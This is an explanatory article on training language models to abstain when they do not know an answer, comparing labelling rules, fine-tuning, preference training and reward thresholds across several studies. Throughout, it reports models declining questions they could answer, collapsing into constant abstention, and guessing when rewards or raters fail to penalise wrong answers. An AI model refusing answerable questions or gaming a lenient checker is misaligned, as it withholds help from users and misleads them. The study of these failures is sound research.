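John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk covered by the news site The Decoder. He compared a model's stored facts to a knowledge graph, and described fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) as teaching the model how to use the graph. The demonstration "Sci-Fi" for the genre of *Star Wars* teaches the model to output what it has stored, provided the graph contains that fact. But if the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, the demonstration "Solo" teaches the model to answer without knowing. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model learns from ChatGPT's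 answers, because ChatGPT has more facts stored than the small model.

Yang and colleagues found evidence for the first failure. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B on 8,000 trivia questions. The model was unlikely to know the answers to about a quarter of them. They taught one copy to say it couldn't answer these questions and another to give the correct answers. The researchers then tested both copies on 1,000 easy questions that the original model had written and answered correctly. The copy trained to abstain answered 95.9% correctly, compared with 87.7% for the copy trained on correct answers. Some of the gap may come from style, because the supplied answers were short phrases, unlike the model's own sentences.

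### Asking the model

Annotators can't see what a model knows, but developers can estimate it by testing the model. They have the model answer a question several times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ, and compare each answer with a recorded one. If too few are right, they label the question "unknown" and train the model to reply "I don't know". Otherwise they train it to give the correct answer, often in the model's own words. Unlike a human label of "unanswerable", this label depends on the model tested, so another model may need the opposite label for the same question.

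Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a question that asks for the name of the dwarf who is a main character in *The Lord of the Rings*. Of ten sampled answers, three are correct (Gimli) and seven are wrong. They count a question as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, so their model learns to answer "Gimli". In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) count a question as known only if all ten are right, so under their rule the same model should learn to say "I don't know".

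The table shows how often each rule would label a question "known", assuming that the ten answers are independent.

| Chance that any one answer is right | "Known" if at least one of ten is right | "Known" only if all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | Almost never |
| 30% | 97% | Almost never |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost always | 35% |
| 99% | Almost always | 90% |

Under the lenient rule, a model often learns to attempt questions it would usually get wrong. Under the strict rule, it learns to decline most questions that it gets right nine times in ten. The better cut-off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer. Developers using reinforcement learning set this trade-off through the size of the reward for abstaining.

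Developers can train a single model to work with several cut-offs. Cheng and colleagues made ten sets of labels, with cut-offs from one in ten to ten in ten, and added a set in which every target was a refusal. They trained one model on all of them, with a line in each prompt giving a confidence level that matched the cut-off. A user could then make the model more or less cautious by changing that line.

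### Five versions of the method

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest rule. The model answers each training question once, and the question counts as uncertain if the answer doesn't match the reference. In the main version, the training text always gives the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The model therefore still learns to state facts it didn't know, but also to say that it is unsure of them.

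A second version replaces the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 stock phrases from the paper that introduced the SelfAware dataset. Some of these phrases suit that dataset's unanswerable questions but are false when a question has an answer that the model doesn't know. When asked where Hippolyte Le Bas died, the trained model replied that it was impossible to know, although the recorded answer is Paris.

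This second version reduced LLaMA-13B's wrong answers on a set of factual questions from 58.5% to 5.7%. Before training, the model answered 41.5% of the questions correctly. Afterwards it attempted 44% of them and got 87.1% of those right, or 38.3% of all the questions.

Zhang and colleagues did not report over-abstention, but it can be calculated from their other figures. The original model was right on 78.5% of the questions that the trained model attempted, and these correct answers covered 34.5% of all questions. It was also right on some questions that the trained model declined, which made up another 7.0% of all questions. The original model therefore answered 41.5% of all questions correctly, and the trained model declined 17% of those. For subject areas left out of the training data, the same calculation gives 40%.

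Yang and colleagues also used fine-tuning but tried several kinds of target. For the Gimli question, the simplest target is the plain answer. The second adds a hedge chosen to match the three correct answers in ten ("I'm not completely sure about this, but"). The third puts the question into the training data ten times, three times with "Gimli" and seven times with an abstention. Models trained on these targets declined 48%, 59% and 68%, respectively, of the questions that the original model got wrong and the trained model still couldn't answer. They also declined 10%, 11% and 16% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. When the original model was only instructed to admit ignorance, it declined 34% of the first group, worse than all three trained models, and 12.5% of the second, worse than the first two.

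Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on labels from the strict rule. They also tried training on preferences that favoured a correct answer over "I don't know" for known questions, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer for unknown ones. One of their methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the language model to favour the preferred replies without a separate reward model.

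Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, used similar preferences in a full RLHF process, which they call reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback. Their labels depend on how many sampled answers are right:

| Sampled answers | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| All right | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Some right | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
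| None right | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |

The Gimli question falls in the middle row, so its label would not show whether the model should abstain. The reward model has to infer that from the pairs for easier and harder questions.

Xu and colleagues started with a reward model trained on public datasets of preferences for helpful replies. It scored a refusal above a wrong answer only 27% of the time on maths word problems that the language model couldn't solve. Further training on the new pairs raised this figure to 65%, and raised the figure for arithmetic questions from 50% to 85%. Reward models trained only on general preferences can therefore score a wrong answer above "I don't know", and labels of this kind correct some of that bias.

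For Llama 3, its 2024 family of models, Meta automated more of the process. The model wrote questions about passages from its own training data and answered each question several times. It then judged whether its answers agreed with the passage and whether they were informative. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the model wrote a refusal for use in training. Meta published no separate measurements of how this step affected correct answers, wrong answers or over-abstention.

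The next table compares results for the other four methods. It uses R-Tuning's second version, the version of Yang and colleagues' method that repeats each question ten times, and Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned model.

| Study and questions | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, facts | 41.5% → 38.3% | 58.5% → 5.7% | 17% |
| Yang and colleagues, trivia | 73.7% → 68.9% | 26.3% → not reported | 16% |
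| Cheng and colleagues, trivia | 37.4% → 28.6% | Not reported → 6.0% | 43% |
| Xu and colleagues, arithmetic | 36.1% → 31.9% | 59.4% → 11.9% | Not measured |

The starting figure for Cheng and colleagues comes from a model told to admit ignorance, and the others come from models without that instruction. All four methods reduced the number of correct answers. OpenAI had warned in 2022 that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it can answer correctly.

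Cheng and colleagues' model declined 43% of the questions that it had originally answered correctly ten times out of ten, which should be the easiest to recognise as known. The most likely reason is the strict cut-off. It labelled 55% of their test questions "unknown", and the training questions came from the same source. By contrast, about a quarter of Yang and colleagues' training questions were ones the model could hardly be expected to know. A 7B model that Yang and colleagues trained with hedged targets declined only 11% of the questions it had answered correctly, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

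The choice of cut-off also affects how good a method looks. Cheng and colleagues add correct answers and proper abstentions together to get a "truthful rate", and they report that it rises as the cut-off gets stricter. Some of this rise is automatic, because a stricter cut-off labels more questions "unknown" and so counts more abstentions as proper. With the cut-off at ten out of ten, a model that declined every question would score 55%, including credit for declining questions that it used to answer correctly nine times in ten.

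### Whether fine-tuning can teach a model when to abstain

Schulman argued in his talk that demonstrations can teach a model how to express doubt but not when, and that learning when requires reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning results suggest that this claim is too strong if the labels come from the model's own answers. Yang and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions, each asking who wrote a scientific paper from 2023 that Llama 2 could not have known about. The original model never abstained. The version trained with verbal hedges declined 80% of these questions but only 4% of 1,000 easy ones. It had trained only on trivia, so it must have learned something more general than which trivia questions to avoid.

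Xu and colleagues viewed fine-tuning less favourably. A model they fine-tuned on arithmetic declined about 80% of maths word problems and solved only 5%, while their reinforcement learning model solved 17%. The comparison is uneven because the reinforcement learning model had practised on word problems, without their recorded answers, and the fine-tuned model had seen only arithmetic. The reinforcement learning model still gave wrong answers to 40% of the word problems.

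Cheng and colleagues' comparison is fairer, because both kinds of training used labels from the same trivia questions. Compared with fine-tuning alone, DPO raised correct answers from 28.6% to 39.3% but reduced proper abstentions from 46.2% to 38.6%, so their total rose by about three points. On the harder Natural Questions, the total fell from 69.9% to 66.5%. Preference training seems to have made the model more willing to answer, which helps on question sets where it knows most of the answers and hurts on those where it doesn't.

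### What people still supply

Sampling replaces the annotator's guess about what the model knows, but people usually still write the questions and reference answers, decide what counts as a match, set the cut-off and word the abstention. Nobody has to write the answers to Xu and colleagues' arithmetic questions, because a calculator can supply them. Llama 3's method takes its reference answers from existing text, so an error in a passage can become an error in the label.

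Some versions use no reference at all. Zhang and colleagues tried sampling ten answers and measuring how much they varied, using entropy:

u = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the ten answers that give a particular reply. If three answers say Gimli and seven say Thorin, u is 0.61. If the seven wrong answers are all different, u is 1.97. The half of the questions with the highest u get the label "unsure". This version was usually slightly better than the version with references at ranking right answers above wrong ones. For word problems, Xu and colleagues similarly ranked an answer above "I don't know" if more than half of the samples agreed.

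A model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it wrongly names Jacob Devlin ten times out of ten, its answers have an entropy of zero, so this method would teach it to say that it is sure. Comparing the answer with a human-written reference would reveal the error. References therefore matter most when the model is consistently wrong, which is also when users are least able to tell from its answers that something is wrong.

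### Where the labels go wrong

Most of these studies check answers at least partly by looking for the reference text in the reply. Cheng and colleagues cite an evaluation in which this method agreed with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA, the source of their questions, and more than 80% of the time on Natural Questions. If the reference is "John F. Kennedy" and a model always writes "JFK", all ten answers fail and even the lenient rule labels the question "unknown". Sampling more answers doesn't help, because they all have the same mismatch.

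The reference answer can also be wrong. TriviaQA records "True" as the answer to whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, but Yang and colleagues point out that there is no conclusive evidence either way. One of the original model's sampled answers said there was no evidence he was afraid, which would count as wrong under this reference. A problem with the question is then labeled as a gap in the model's knowledge.

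Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. A model that picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so the lenient rule would label almost every multiple-choice question "known". A rule based on a single try, like R-Tuning's, would label a quarter of them "known". The smallest model that Zhang and colleagues tested was right on only 21% of the four-option questions in one test set, no better than guessing. After training with stock phrases for uncertain questions, it attempted 6% of these test questions and got 22% of those right, so its "known" labels probably reflected little except luck.

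Luck also distorts measurements of over-abstention. Llama 2-Chat 13B answered 47% of another set of four-option questions correctly. If it either knew the answer or picked an option at random, it knew the answers to about 30% of the questions and guessed correctly on the other 17% or so. After Yang and colleagues added 284 multiple-choice examples to the training data, their most cautious version declined 45% of the questions that the original had got right. Many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case the model was right to decline the questions.

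Labels also go out of date when the model changes, and training alone can cause this. In the R-Tuning experiment with LLaMA-13B, the labels came from the original model, which answered 41.5% of the factual questions correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning with all the reference answers raised this to 66.5%, perhaps partly by teaching the model what form of answer to give. Training could therefore enable the model to answer many questions it had originally got wrong, but training on the labels taught it to decline such questions.

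Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on its own labels and on labels from other models. With its own labels, it answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly and wrongly declined 19.2%. With labels from Mistral, it answered 18.4% correctly and wrongly declined 27.7%. With labels from Baichuan2, the figures were 8.9% and 36.4%. This resembles the annotator who writes "I don't know" for a model that does know. But the other models' labels also marked many questions "unknown", so the mismatch may not explain the whole loss.

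The right label also depends on whether the model has access to documents. A model that can't name a paper's author from memory may be able to read the name on a retrieved page, so a label made without the page would teach it to refuse a question it could answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that search for documents before answering. It also tests a method that adds documents to the training prompts and sets the target to a correct answer or a refusal based on what the model knows when given those documents.

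Even if the model does not change, the label may depend on how the question is worded. OpenAI noted that ChatGPT could claim not to know an answer and then give it correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly. Developers could sample answers to several phrasings, but this would take more compute.

Long replies are harder to label because they often mix right and wrong statements. Schulman gave the extreme case of 100 lines of code with a single error. Labelling the whole request "unknown" would teach the model to withhold the 99 correct lines, but labelling it "known" would not teach it to express uncertainty about the wrong one.

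## Rewarding "I don't know" during reinforcement learning

Supervised training on a model's own answers needs a cut-off that sorts questions into known and unknown, but reinforcement learning can work without one. Developers choose the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and these determine how sure the model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

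### The abstention threshold

Call the three rewards r_c (correct), r_w (wrong) and r_a (abstain). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p × r_c + (1 − p) × r_w on average, and abstaining earns r_a. Answering therefore pays when

p > (r_a − r_w) / (r_c − r_w)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
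| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.3 | 65% |

The top row is the usual reward for tasks with checkable answers. It scores wrong answers no lower than abstentions, so the model should always guess. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, a model that is 60% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 40% sure loses 0.2. If the reward for a wrong answer is −9, even a model that is 80% sure loses a point on average by answering.

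Adding the same amount to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. Rewarding abstentions therefore has the same effect on the threshold as penalising errors more heavily. In the table, raising r_a from 0 to 0.3 moves the threshold as much as raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to about 1.86.

Annotators' preferences also imply a threshold. Suppose annotators who know the facts choose a correct answer over "I don't know" 95% of the time, and "I don't know" over a wrong answer 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives score gaps of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 and ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41. The threshold is 0.41 / (0.41 + 2.94), or about 12%, so the model should guess even when it is probably wrong. For a threshold of 50%, annotators would have to choose "I don't know" over a wrong answer 95% of the time. If they prefer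 wrong answers to abstentions, as participants did when rating their satisfaction in Nahar and colleagues' study, the threshold is below zero and the model should never abstain.

### A reward model that decides when to decline

GopherCite, a DeepMind system from 2022, supports its answers with quotations. Menick and colleagues trained its language model to answer every question and used a reward model to decide when the system should decline. For each question, the system searched the web and wrote up to 64 candidate answers with quotations. The reward model scored them, and the user saw the best one unless its score fell below a fixed cut-off, in which case the system replied "I don't know".

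The reward model was trained on 33,242 pairs of answers rated by annotators. Like the annotators, it was given the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the web page. Its scores picked out good answers better than the probabilities the language model assigned to its own answers.

Menick and colleagues tested the system on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 requests for explanations from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum. An answer counted as good if annotators found it plausible and supported by its quotation. When the system attempted only about 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5. The table shows these results per 100 questions.

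| | Natural Questions, all attempted | Natural Questions, 70 attempted | ELI5, all attempted | ELI5, 70 attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 80 | 63 | 67 | 56 |
| Bad answers | 20 | 7 | 33 | 14 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, GopherCite gave up 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones. If a good answer earns 1 point, a bad answer loses 1 and declining earns 0, its total would fall from 60 to 56, so declining this often makes sense only if a bad answer does more harm than a good answer does good. On ELI5, it gave up 11 good answers to avoid 19 bad ones, and its total would rise from 34 to 42. These are estimates from small test sets. Developers can change GopherCite's cut-off without retraining, so they could choose a lower one for questions like those in Natural Questions.

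Reinforcement learning itself helped less than might be expected. On Natural Questions, the best version was trained only to imitate highly rated answers, and the reward model chose among its candidates. A version also trained with reinforcement learning did worse, giving good answers 75% of the time. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the candidates less varied, leaving the reward model less to choose from. On ELI5, the version with reinforcement learning did best.

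The system attempted every question on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and did little better than the original Gopher model. Annotators found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% were both true and informative, compared with 21% for Gopher. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A higher cut-off might not have removed this answer, because annotators had rated it plausible and supported, and the reward model learned to predict those ratings.

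The TruthfulQA results also show a drawback of training a model always to answer. About 10% of the original model's replies were true but uninformative, as "I don't know" would be. GopherCite gave almost no such replies, and 22% of its replies were true, compared with 31% of the original model's.

WebGPT, an OpenAI system from the same period, handled doubt within the language model itself. According to Menick and colleagues, its human demonstrations included evasive answers, so the model could learn to evade a question partly or completely. This allows partial answers as well as full answers and "I don't know". But there is no cut-off to adjust after training, and the person writing an evasive demonstration has to guess which questions the model can't answer, whereas GopherCite's reward model judged the answer the language model had actually written.

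### How much human feedback SALU used

SALU ("Self-Aware LLM for Unanswerability") appears to be a more direct case of people rewarding abstention. In *Harnessing RLHF for Robust Unanswerability Recognition and Trustworthy Response Generation in LLMs*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions in Chinese from retrieved passages, or to give a fixed abstention phrase if the passages lacked the answer. They then applied "reinforcement learning with human feedback", using a reward model trained on human preference labels.

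It is unclear how much human rating this involved, because the description of the method and experimental set-up doesn't give the number of pairs, the number of annotators or their rate of agreement. The dataset's labels also largely determine the intended scores. A correct answer or a justified abstention should score high, and a made-up answer to an unanswerable question should score very low. If the dataset labels a question unanswerable, a program can detect the fixed abstention phrase and assign the reward without a human rater.

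Lin and colleagues also gave a larger reward for a justified abstention, and a larger penalty for an invented answer, when the model was confident in its reply. They measured confidence by the average log-probability of the words in the reply. This measure is doubtful for a fixed phrase. Suppose the phrase has ten words and the model gives the first a probability of only 30%. The other nine are then almost certain, so the average corresponds to a probability of 89% per word. The model will be scored as confident even if it was unsure whether to abstain.

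In the reported results, SALU invented answers to 1.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with nearly 90% for a model trained only to answer. However, supervised training had already lowered SALU's rate considerably before the feedback phase. People rated the finished system's abstentions 4.8 out of 5 for appropriateness, but those ratings were used to evaluate the system, not to train it. SALU is therefore weak evidence about what models can learn from human ratings.

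### Changing the reward for abstaining

Experiments with verifiable rewards show the effect of the threshold more clearly, because researchers can change one number at a time. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know". They trained two small models on four-option questions from medical entrance exams and tested them on about 100 more. Each cell for a model gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

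| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model abstained. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which equals the threshold at that reward, so abstaining never earns more than guessing. The smaller model abstained on 7% of questions at a reward of −0.25 and on all of them at 0.3. Its overall accuracy was just under 50%. If it could hardly tell which of its answers were right, it would do best to answer everything when the threshold was well below its accuracy and nothing when the threshold was above it. It could tell to some extent, since about 70% of the answers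 it attempted at a reward of 0 were right, but it no longer used this ability at 0.3.

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. The figures for the larger model support this less clearly. At a reward of 0, the model gave as many wrong answers as before training and fewer correct ones. At 0.3, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but 17 fewer correct ones. That is an improvement only for users whom a wrong answer hurts more than a correct one helps.

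In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) report better results from a larger set of experiments, using a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, so the confidence threshold for answering is λ / (1 + λ). They trained copies of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and about 15% of its answers were wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2% were wrong. These models abstained on roughly 5 to 10% of easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of hard ones, so they had learned to tell the two apart.

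On harder maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model gave these results:

| Penalty λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

Setting λ to 1 almost halved the errors while losing only one correct answer in 100. Raising it to 10 prevented another 3.5 errors per 100 problems but lost about 25 correct answers, or seven for each error avoided. The more cautious model is therefore better only if an error does more than about seven times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

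Some of the abstentions were unnecessary. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave the puzzle model trained with λ = 1 another try at the same prompt whenever it abstained, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. So whether it abstained depended partly on the reasoning it happened to sample, not only on whether it could solve the puzzle.

Telling a model about the penalty for wrong answers is a poor substitute for training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of questions wrong. With an error rate of 10% and a penalty of 100, a model that always answers loses about 9 points per question, while one that always abstains loses nothing. A model trained with different penalties stated in its prompts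 responded to them only weakly and did not match models each trained with a single penalty.

### When the model never tries abstaining

A reward for abstaining has no direct effect if the model never abstains during training. The algorithm in these experiments samples several replies to each question, compares their rewards, and makes the higher-reward replies more likely. If all the sampled replies are answers, the comparison doesn't show whether "I don't know" would have been better.

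Jha and colleagues ran into this problem with open-ended maths questions. Before training, the smaller model answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of them, even though it was prompted to abstain unless it was certain. With eight replies per question, only about one group of replies in 400 would contain an abstention. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, the model never abstained, though it got better at maths and 66% of its answers were correct.

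To make abstentions more common, the researchers first trained the model to imitate examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of questions and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Per 100 questions, it made 8 fewer errors than the model that never abstained, but also gave 31 fewer correct answers. Choosing which examples to label "I don't know" based on what the model got wrong produced even worse results, with 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues think this was because those labels made the model abstain on about 60% of questions before reinforcement learning began, and it never recovered.

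Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, show how the penalty can cancel out. They stated a threshold τ in each prompt and gave a reward of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p, the probability of a correct answer, is above τ. The algorithm then takes each reply's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other replies in its group. The table shows the result for two groups of four replies.

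| Group | Reply | τ = 0.65 | τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong | Each right answer | +0.67 | +0.67 |
| | Each wrong answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Two right, one wrong, one abstention | The abstention | −0.02 | +0.18 |

In the group without an abstention, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels the change. In the other group, training goes from slightly discouraging abstention to clearly encouraging it.

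The study, published in October 2026, trained a 14-billion-parameter model in 12 runs on 504 trivia questions. The original model attempted 79% of the test questions and got 43% of those attempts wrong. After training, it attempted between 28% and 46%, depending on the method, and got 22% to 31% of those attempts wrong. The study also tested which changes to the training helped, but those results were inconclusive. For instance, making the reward depend on the stated threshold raised the average score in two runs and lowered it in the third, and the confidence interval included zero. Three runs per method are too few to show whether such a change works.

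Terven and colleagues had more success with a design like GopherCite's. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate scorer to predict whether its answers were correct, using automatic checks instead of human ratings. The system then showed 31% of its answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. But on questions from Natural Questions, even this version scored slightly below a system that always abstained.

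They also discuss TruthRL, another method that gives different rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors. It uses one fixed set of rewards, and a language model checks the answers. Because its data and training also differ from theirs, they can't use its results to tell which part of their own method needs changing.

### Collapse into constant abstention

If the penalty for a wrong answer is too high, a model can stop answering altogether. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and school maths problems. The model received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were correct. At that accuracy, answering every question and abstaining on every question earn the same average score if λ is 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model with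 penalties above and below this value.

| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems on which the trained model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 99% or more (two runs) |

With a penalty of 9.4, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those would have earned about a full point each, so constant abstention was not the best policy under this reward. The researchers tested no penalty between 2.9 and 9.4, so it is unclear where the change happens and whether a value in between would have produced a selective model.

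Their analysis of the training algorithm suggests why the easy problems were lost too. If the model answers a problem with probability h, the average push towards answering it is proportional to

h × (1 − h) × (average reward for answering − reward for abstaining)

With a penalty of 9.4, the difference in rewards is +1 for a problem the model always solves and 0.5 − 0.5 × 9.4 = −4.2 for one it solves half the time. If h is the same for both, the harder problem pushes the model towards abstaining more than four times as strongly as the easier one pushes it towards answering. An update on one problem also changes what the model does on others, so training on hard problems can make it abstain on easy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover on logic and coding tasks, and it is a likely explanation for the maths results too.

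The factor h × (1 − h) makes the collapse hard to reverse. It falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. By then, most groups of eight replies contain no answers, so the model rarely receives the reward it would earn by answering an easy problem. In one of the two runs, answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 50.

The run with a penalty of 2.9 avoided this collapse, although the model's initial accuracy of 70% was below the 75% it needed. Within 40 steps, practice had raised its accuracy above 75% on the problems it answered, and answering began to yield more reward on average than abstaining. In the two runs that collapsed, accuracy reached only 80% and 77%, short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering. The outcome depends on whether the model improves faster than it learns to abstain, a race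 that gives the paper its title.

The same race could explain what Mohamadi and colleagues found with their logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at around step 80, and a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the run had collapsed. By step 300, it abstained on only 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with generous rewards for trying and making them stricter once the model has improved enough that trying would still earn more reward than not trying. For abstention, that would mean starting with a low penalty for errors and raising it later. They haven't tested the schedule on abstention, but on logic problems it kept the model from collapsing in all three runs. The penalty also can't be raised indefinitely. If practice raises accuracy to 79%, as it did in one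 of the runs with a low penalty, the rule allows a penalty of up to 0.79 / 0.21, or about 3.8.

### Rewarding the reason for abstaining

All these rewards treat every "I don't know" the same. Abstain-R1, the 3-billion-parameter model trained partly on deliberately broken maths problems, also earned points for explaining what was missing from a question. On a test by Liang and colleagues, it abstained on 68% of unanswerable questions, up from 9%, and both abstained and gave a correct explanation on 55%, up from 1%. Over-abstention hardly changed, rising from 19% to 20% of answerable questions.

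Part of this gain came from learning what kind of reply to give. The original model already abstained on 59% of unanswerable questions and explained 44% correctly when its prompt included five worked examples, only one of which was unanswerable. Training still gave better results, including more correct answers to answerable questions (57% compared with 50%).

When Liang and colleagues removed the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions, the model abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions but also on 36% of answerable ones, and its correct answers fell from 57% to 46%. When they instead left unanswerable questions out of the training, the model abstained on only 4% of them and answered 67.5% of the answerable ones correctly. The model learned to explain mostly from the examples it imitated before reinforcement learning. It explained only 8.5% of unanswerable questions correctly without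 that stage, but still explained 50% correctly without the reward for explanations.

Language models, not people, judged these explanations. A language model wrote the examples and reference explanations, a small model compared the explanations with the references during training, and a stronger one did so in the final test. An explanation can match the reference and still be of little use to the person asking, while a useful explanation may earn no credit if it differs from the reference.

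### What people can reward and a checker cannot

People can judge explanations like these without a reference answer. An annotator can prefer "I don't know who wrote it, but searching for the exact title should find it" to a bare "I don't know". Annotators can also reward a model for answering the part of a question it is sure about and declining the rest. A program that looks for a fixed phrase or compares an answer with a stored one gives no credit for either.

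People can also recognise a correct answer in unexpected wording. Terven and colleagues had a person review 150 replies, with the help of labels suggested by ChatGPT. The automatic check had marked 62 of them wrong, and the reviewer judged 40 of those to be right. This is not an error rate for the whole test, because the researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, but such mistakes also affect training. If a checker rejects a share f of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, the model earns credit for only p × (1 − f) of its answers. Answering then pays only if

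p > threshold / (1 − f)

If f is 20%, an intended threshold of 50% becomes 62.5%. An intended threshold of 85% becomes 106%, so even a model that is always right would earn more by abstaining. Annotators who accept correct paraphrases would remove this distortion, but they can also approve wrong answers.

Many questions have no stored answer to check against. GopherCite's ELI5 questions required explanations, and a reward model trained on annotators' ratings could still pick out the weaker explanations. None of the experiments with verifiable rewards tested abstention on such questions.

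Finally, annotators can account for the stakes of a question. A fixed penalty for wrong answers sets the same confidence threshold for every question, but a user may want a guess that is 70% likely to be right about a film's release date and not about a drug dose. If annotators consistently prefer "I don't know" to a wrong dose, but only slightly prefer it to a wrong date, a reward model trained on their choices would learn a larger score gap for the dose, and so set a higher threshold for answering. Developers could also set a penalty for each subject by hand, but they would still need people to judge how much harm an error does in each.

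## What happens when raters miss wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if someone notices that an answer is wrong. The thresholds calculated so far assume a checker that catches every error. Human raters miss some errors, and a wrong answer they approve gets the same reward as a right one.

### A threshold for fallible raters

Suppose an approved answer earns 1 point, a rejected answer loses 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Raters approve every right answer, but they also approve a share m of the wrong ones. A wrong answer then earns m − (1 − m), or 2m − 1, on average. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p + (1 − p)(2m − 1), which is more than zero when

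p > (1 − 2m) / (2 − 2m)

| Wrong answers that raters approve (m) | Abstention threshold |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | 0% |
| More than 50% | None: guessing always pays |

If raters miss a quarter of wrong answers, a model that is 35% sure gets a higher average reward for answering than for abstaining, although the developer wanted it to abstain below 50%. If raters miss half, a wrong answer gets the same average reward as "I don't know", so the model does at least as well by guessing as by abstaining.

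The formula is only an illustration, because it assumes that raters are equally likely to miss any wrong answer, that they never reject a right one, and that the reward model reproduces their verdicts exactly. If raters instead approve a fraction a of right answers, and a is greater than m, the threshold becomes (1 − 2m) / (2(a − m)). Raters who miss 20% of wrong answers and reject 20% of right ones give a threshold of 50%, the same as perfect raters, because the two kinds of error cancel out. If raters miss a larger share of wrong answers than they reject of right ones, the threshold falls below 50%, which encourages guessing. The opposite imbalance raises it and encourages over-abstention.

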